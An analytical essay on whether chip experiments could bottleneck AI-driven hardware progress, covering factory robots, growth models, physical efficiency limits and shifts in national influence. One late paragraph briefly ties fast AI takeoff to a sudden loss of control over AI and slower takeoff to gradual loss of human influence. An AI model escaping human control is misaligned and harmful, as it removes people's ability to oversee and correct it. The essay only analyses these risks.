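Samsung has announced the most detailed plans. In March 2026, it said it would turn all its factories worldwide into "AI-driven factories" by 2030, according to Soha's *Samsung hướng tới nhà máy AI toàn cầu vào năm 2030*. Separate robots would run production lines, move materials and assemble products, and humanoid robots would do the more complicated work. Soha describes this as a roadmap, not a working system.

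According to *삼성 "반도체 공장 무인화"* (ETNews, November 2026), Samsung's new robotics team plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start using robots in its chip factories in 2028. People still do work such as equipment maintenance, parts supply and building management. Maintenance matters most for experiments, but the article gives no sign that robots can do it yet.

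Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, reports that the three rival memory makers are working on common charging standards for mobile factory robots. These standards should make robots cheaper to install, but charging is far from the hardest problem.

The results so far come mostly from packaging, which encloses finished chips and connects them to the outside. Samsung says its converted packaging lines need about 85% fewer production staff, have nearly 90% fewer equipment failures and are more than twice as efficient, according to Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire*. These gains cover only part of Samsung's packaging and none of the factories that print circuits on wafers.

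A labour dispute in spring 2026 indirectly tested those factories. Clubic reports that output fell by 18% in Samsung's highly automated memory factories and by more than half on its foundry lines, which depend more on workers. The comparison is rough because Clubic doesn't report how many workers stopped work in each place or for how long. But it fits the idea that fixed automation works best when a factory makes the same product repeatedly. A research line changes what it makes even more often than a foundry does.

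### How fast could robots multiply?

Once robots can do the work, someone has to build enough of them. In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. They use two methods:

- **Factories that build factories.** In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much as it already had. Davidson and Hadshar think that abundant AI thinking could cut this by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.
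- **Robots that pay for themselves.** An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive as the average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years, but cheap AI thinking could lower it again to about one.

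Both methods assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and the second also assumes that robots can do every physical task a person can. Neither method therefore estimates how soon capable robots will arrive. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar have little confidence in their exact figure, and they end their appendix by suggesting a few years instead of one.

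SoTA Letters claims that robotics lacks this kind of feedback loop, because a better robot does not design or train its successor. The two views are compatible, since robots could assemble more robots of the same kind while AI and people worked on the next design. Davidson and Hadshar expect production to make robots cheaper, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

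Doubling times matter less for chip experiments than for the whole economy, because so few specialists work on a leading process that a thousand capable robots might be enough for one company's research. Manufacturers had built as many as 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, so 1% of that number might be enough if the robots were capable.

A growing robot workforce would help more with the supply of machines. Robots could help build etching machines, scanners and new factories, and shortages of these also limit experiments. But the one-year estimate uses averages for manufacturing as a whole. Lithography scanners are much harder to make than most products, so their number would probably grow more slowly at first.

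### What robots can't speed up

In the hypothetical research budget from the growth models, the physical share is 0.475. If robots made hands-on work abundant, only machines would remain scarce, and the physical share would fall to 0.3. This drop gives a rough idea of how much robots could help before anyone builds more machines.

| ρ | Ceiling with human experimenters | Ceiling with unlimited robots |
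|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.4 times the original rate | 11 times |
| −1 | 2.1 times | 3.3 times |

In this calculation, unlimited robots raise the ceiling on research by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. The gain would be larger if experimenters had a greater weight than assumed here, or if robots built more machines.

More machines would allow more experiments at once, but each one would take just as long. The A-Lab's recipe is a small-scale example. Its furnaces first warm up at 2°C a minute, so they take about two hours and 20 minutes to reach 300°C. Heating to 900°C, for example, would take another 40 minutes, and the samples then stay hot for four hours. That makes seven hours before cooling starts. Mixing the powders takes only nine minutes and scanning the result takes eight, so faster robot arms would hardly shorten the cycle.

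### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Some growth models reach infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or a singularity. Ord shows that this is much harder to achieve when each round of a feedback loop takes time. His theorem requires the times of the infinitely many rounds to add up to a finite total, and capability to grow without limit as the rounds continue.

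Solomonoff's toy model meets the first condition because each round takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. If the rounds instead take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any number of years. Only a finite number of rounds can then happen before any given date.

The size of each improvement matters little. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time even if every round adds the same amount, as long as the rounds shorten fast enough. Otherwise, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite time, so capability stays finite however large each finite improvement is. Doing well on one of Ord's two conditions therefore can't make up for failing the other.

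A chip cycle with a minimum length of several months doesn't meet the first condition. Capable robots might shorten that minimum by removing delays, but they couldn't reduce it to zero. For example, if every round included a 1,000-hour reliability test, there would be fewer than nine rounds a year even if everything else were instant. A minimum above zero rules out a vertical asymptote in the chip technology loop, though few people expect infinite progress. The more practical question is how fast hardware could improve once the rounds stop getting shorter.

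Ord answers that if each round then improves performance by the same percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential. The table applies this to two lengths of factory run, the usual 120 days at 2 nanometres and the 15 days that Rapidus promises for urgent lots, counting each run as one round. The gains per round are invented.

| Gain per round | Growth in a year with 120-day rounds | Growth in a year with 15-day rounds |
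|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 12% | 1.4 times | 16 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 84 times |

If each round takes 120 days, it has to yield a gain of about 12% to match the old trend of doubling every two years. The same gain every 15 days would produce much faster growth, though researchers would probably learn less from each hurried round. A minimum time per round could therefore allow anything from ordinary progress to a boom.

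The full feedback loop also takes longer than one factory run. OpenAI expected Jalapeño to take about 13 months just from tape-out to first deployment. Companies can work on several generations at once, so new chips may arrive more often than that, but lessons from one generation still take that long to reach the AI that designs a later one.

Ord expects growth to speed up while AI shortens generation times, until each loop reaches its minimum. Capable robots would extend this period for hardware by removing delays in experiments caused by waiting for people. The minimum would differ greatly between kinds of chip research. A new design for an existing process might take months, while Ord puts the loop for a successor to EUV lithography at decades, the far end of the range.

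## How long could a stall be put off, and what would it change?

In the simplest growth model, running ten times as many experiments would delay a stall by only about four years, though hardware would improve far more before the stall. Better designs, more chips of existing types and better AI software could keep AI improving for some years afterward. If capable robots arrive within 10 to 15 years of AI taking over the thinking, hardware progress might never fall below its old rate. If they take much longer, AI progress would probably slow, and the countries and firms that make advanced chips would gain influence.

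### Ten times as many experiments

In the ten-year example from the growth models, abundant AI thinking raised yearly research input to 3.3 times its old level, and a fixed supply of experiments capped it there. If AI guidance, better-chosen experiments, extra shifts and new machines together made experiments ten times as plentiful, the cap would rise to about 33 times the old level. This example again assumes that cumulative research had been growing by 7% a year and that r is 5.

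The earlier formula, (1 − 1/m)/g, gives the time until progress returns to its old rate. With a jump m of 33.3 and earlier growth g of 7% a year, that is about 14 years. By then cumulative research has grown 33-fold, or doubled about five times, so performance per dollar has doubled about 25 times.

Without the extra experiments, the return came after ten years and about nine doublings. Even unlimited experiments would delay it only to 14.3 years (1/0.07).

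A tenfold increase in research input is also a generous assumption. By the earlier rough estimate, ten times as much hands-on work multiplies research input by only about 2.3, because machines stay scarce. With that gain, progress returns to its old rate after about 12 years and 15 doublings.

### Why 25 doublings won't happen

Twenty-five doublings would make computing about 40 million times cheaper. In the formula, the first doubling takes 23 days, but a 2-nanometre wafer typically spends 120 days in the factory, so the early part of the boom is impossible.

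Physics also limits how efficient chips can become. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a conventional chip can perform at most 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple 4-bit operations per joule, given the energy it must lose in switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current. According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), that leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement, or between seven and eight doublings. A completely different technology might approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Forethought estimates that this limit would allow about 3 million times the efficiency of today's chips, which is still only 22 doublings.

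Energy efficiency affects performance per dollar through the cost of electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimate that electricity makes up about 10% of the cost of running an A100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2020. If chips became free but used as much power as before, computing would be only ten times cheaper. If they also became 200 times more efficient, computing would be 2,000 times cheaper, which is 11 doublings of performance per dollar. That is a rough ceiling for conventional chips at today's electricity prices.

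So r has to fall as chips approach these limits, and each further doubling will take much more research. The table compares r dropping to 2 at the start with r staying at 5. Each cell gives the time until progress is back to 35% a year and the number of doublings by then.

| | Ceiling of 3.3 times | Ceiling of 33 times |
|---|---|---|
| r stays at 5 | 10 years, 9 doublings | 14 years, 25 doublings |
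| r drops to 2 | 1.4 years, 1 doubling | 5.3 years, 7 doublings |

The tenfold increase buys just under four years in both rows. But with the lower r, those four years are most of the boom.

### A single gain or steady growth

Most ways to get more out of human experimenters work only once, but companies can also keep adding people and machines. The next table compares a one-time tenfold gain in experiments at the start with growth of 10% a year from the old level. Ten percent a year is about as fast as the number of specialists can grow if each takes seven years to train. Both columns keep r at 5, so they show the pattern and are not a forecast.

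| Years after the start | Doubling time after a tenfold gain | Doubling time with 10% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 13 months |
| 20 | 34 months | 15 months |
| 30 | 51 months | 16 months |

The one-time tenfold gain brings faster progress for the first six or seven years and slower progress after that, but its early lead is large enough that total performance stays ahead for about 36 years. A company that cares mainly about the next decade should therefore prefer it. Only continued growth prevents a stall, though, and 7% a year would be enough. The number of machines would have to grow at that pace too, and the Samsung engineer estimates that advanced chip capacity is growing 14% a year. If research lines can expand as fast as production has, a severe stall looks unlikely even without robots.

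### Moving effort away from experiments

Companies can also focus on work where experiments matter less. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to start with the improvements that take effect soonest, mainly in software, then move to chip designs that need no factory changes.

*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) argues that human designers have missed large gains. A well-funded company seriously considers perhaps 50 to 100 fundamentally different designs for each chip generation. The paper's main example is how chips run language models. Reading a prompt takes a lot of calculation, while writing the answer mostly involves fetching data from memory. Separate hardware for the two stages could handle 1.8 to 2.5 times as much work, yet for years the major companies sold one kind of chip for both.

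Sankaralingam, who works at NVIDIA, gave language models descriptions of 165 design problems with the published solutions removed. The models found a workable mechanism 95% of the time, and in 32% of cases it was the published one. They may have seen some of those solutions in training, and nobody has manufactured the resulting designs. But the test suggests that AI could try many more designs than people have.

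Some of these designs could use older manufacturing processes, which engineers already understand well. *Defying Moore*, an article that Sankaralingam co-wrote, estimates how much faster a language model would run if its chip moved from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one. It estimates that about 64% of the running time goes to calculation, 26% to moving data to and from memory, and 10% to other delays. The newer process makes calculation 14.5 times as fast but does not speed up memory, so the whole chip speeds up by at most 2.9 times. A specialised 12-nanometre design called Galileo beat NVIDIA's A100 and H100 in simulation, although those chips use newer processes. However, the NVIDIA chips date from 2020 and 2022, and making memory faster would also require developing new manufacturing processes.

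These gains run out because a design can only rearrange the transistors it has. *The Accelerator Wall* studied data on thousands of chips and concluded that returns to specialisation diminish once the number of transistors on a chip stops growing. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (2026) likewise attributes the past decade's specialised hardware partly to the steady supply of extra transistors. If design alone can deliver the two- to fourfold gain estimated earlier, that equals two to four years of progress at the old rate.

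Buyers could also get more computing per dollar by choosing cheaper chips. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Chip performance per dollar* that Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300. Part of this gap is an artefact of comparing what Google pays its manufacturing partners with what NVIDIA charges its customers. The rest is a real saving, but a buyer can make it only once. Buyers are already moving in this direction. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of TPUs shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

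The most direct response to a stall is to make more chips of existing types. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The ratio suggests that spending grows about 1.7-fold a year, which could continue for a while even if chips stopped improving. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processor chips themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025. Expanding packaging with known methods would therefore raise output without new experiments at the leading edge, though new packaging methods need experiments too.

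Electricity would eventually stop this expansion. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold. If the expansion continued at 1.7-fold a year with no gain in efficiency, that rise would take about nine years, and some of it has already happened since the estimate. Money might run out sooner, because spending on chips can't grow faster than the economy for long.

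AI software has more room to improve than chip technology. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Removing a 1.49-fold hardware gain leaves a factor of about 3.4 to 6.7, although some of that may come from competition between AI companies. Forethought estimates the total room for software improvement at about 12 orders of magnitude, with large uncertainty, compared with about 6 for chip technology. Software researchers still need computing power for their experiments, so software progress may slow long before it reaches that limit.

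Better software also lets the same budget run more artificial researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that, at recent rates of progress, their number could grow 18-fold in little more than a year. The chip industry took more than four decades to expand its human research effort that much. But the paper applies this calculation only to the cognitive part of research, because artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data.

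### The race with capable robots

These gains fade while robots improve, so the outcome depends on which happens faster once AI takes over the thinking in chip research. If AI takes over later than expected, robots will have more time to improve beforehand.

Suppose that, in the original example with a 3.3-fold ceiling and r at 5, capable robots double yearly research input when they arrive. A doubling is in the middle of the range estimated earlier for unlimited robots without extra machines.

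| | Robots arrive in year 3 | Robots arrive in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time just before | 12 months | 40 months |
| Doubling time just after | 6 months | 20 months |
| Progress falls back to its old rate | Year 14 | Year 22 |

If the robots arrive early, progress is still at about twice its old rate when they take over, so there is no stall before then. If they arrive late, progress has already been below its old rate for ten years, and the robots lift it above that rate for only two years. Late robots could do much more if they also built and installed machines. If experiments then grew by 14% a year, performance per dollar would eventually double every year.

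Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots would exist at scale by 2043, assuming the necessary AI existed too. If AI took over chip research in 2030, for example, robots arriving in 2043 would come 13 years later. In the tenfold case with r at 5, progress would still be slightly above its old rate by then. If r had dropped to 2, the stall would have started in the mid-2030s.

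### How much do hardware limits matter?

Davidson and colleagues think that progress is likely to accelerate despite the bottlenecks. They put the chance at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and at 90% once AI and robots also run chip production. Their main reason is the high historical value of r, which leaves a wide margin for inputs that AI can't replace. Another reason, once production is included, is that doubling the number of robots roughly doubles how many more they can build. In the 2026 growth model by Davidson and colleagues, though, overcoming bottlenecks depends on fast automation, and chip experiments might take years to automate. The percentages also don't cover when progress would accelerate.

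Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected much slower hardware progress, with performance per dollar improving 10- to 100-fold over about 15 years, or 17% to 36% a year. They noted that transistor density was rising more slowly with each new process and that clock speeds had barely improved since the mid-2000s. They also cited a physical limit that stops engineers from continually lowering the voltage to save power, which is that a conventional transistor at room temperature needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. They expected most gains to come from chip design and doubted that AI would speed up progress much.

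Progress since then has beaten the forecast. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. At 49%, the gain over 15 years would be about 400-fold. Three years is a short period, though, and growth was uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over. The average is the same over a longer period, with the GB300 offering about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016.

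Still, the total could stay within the forecast range if growth slowed to about 33% a year from 2026. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were also right about where the gains would come from. The GB300 has 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100, although both chips use versions of the same TSMC process. Their doubts about AI remain untested, because AI did little of the world's chip research in those years.

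Chan and colleagues focus on software because hardware improvements usually depend on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles, while developers can use better AI for research almost immediately. They cite estimates that the software equivalent of r is between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. A hardware stall that began a decade later would have little effect on an explosion that fast.

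In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, software experiments have to grow with the largest AI models. If that is right, hardware would instead limit AI progress from the start. Chan and colleagues also say that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, partly because scientific experiments take time.

### What a stall would do to AI progress

A hardware stall would make AI progress more expensive before slowing it down. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, and the cost of training grows 3.5-fold. If performance per dollar stopped improving, costs would have to rise about fivefold a year for computing power to keep growing at the same rate.

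Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology can't sustain acceleration by themselves. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as AI and robots take over chip production too. A shortage of experimenters fits this scenario best and could make its slow early phase last longer.

In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down. The world would have very capable AI while hardware still improved at the speed of factories and laboratories. Experimenters would matter most in this scenario, because their work would help determine how long the slow period lasted. According to 80,000 Hours, such a period could begin because, without robots, extra AI thinking becomes less and less useful, until a new chip earns less than it costs to make.

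In the rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip technology and production so much that nobody notices a slowdown. But AI can shorten those delays only by finding better ways to build factories, chips and robots, and people would have to run at least the first experiments. This scenario therefore requires either very good prediction or very fast robot development.

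The pace of AI progress affects which dangers are most urgent. 80,000 Hours links a takeoff lasting months to a sudden loss of control over AI or a sudden concentration of power, and one lasting 5 to 20 years to a gradual loss of human influence. A stall would give governments more time to respond, mainly to dangers that depend on more computing power, but would do little about harmful uses of existing AI.

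### Who would gain influence

If software alone drove rapid progress, the owners of existing chips and the best algorithms would control it. Davidson and colleagues expect control to fall to the United States, and possibly to a single company. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could then turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

Progress that also depends on better chips would spread power more widely. Davidson and colleagues say Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain indirect influence through the chip supply chain. If progress depended on building factories and robots at scale, China and the Gulf states would become more important, because they can expand industry quickly.

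Davidson and colleagues don't discuss experimenters, but a shortage of them would presumably strengthen the same chipmaking countries. Rivals can copy a design file in seconds, but they need years to train a team that can bring up a new process. Governments might treat such teams as strategic assets and try to keep them from moving abroad. The experimenters would also gain bargaining power, probably more than Samsung's production workers had in their 2026 dispute, because experimenters are harder to replace.

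A stall would also help countries that are behind catch up, because the leaders would advance more slowly. China is far behind in computing capacity, with Huawei's data centre in Horinger having only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI. But the export restrictions on China apply to the most advanced processes, and *Defying Moore* argues that good designs on a 12-nanometre process can make up for much of the difference. If the newest processes stopped improving, the restrictions would protect a smaller lead.

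Capable robots would eventually take away the bargaining power of the technicians who run the experiments. Recordings of experienced technicians at work would help train those robots, so the technicians have a good reason to refuse to wear cameras, or to charge a lot for it.
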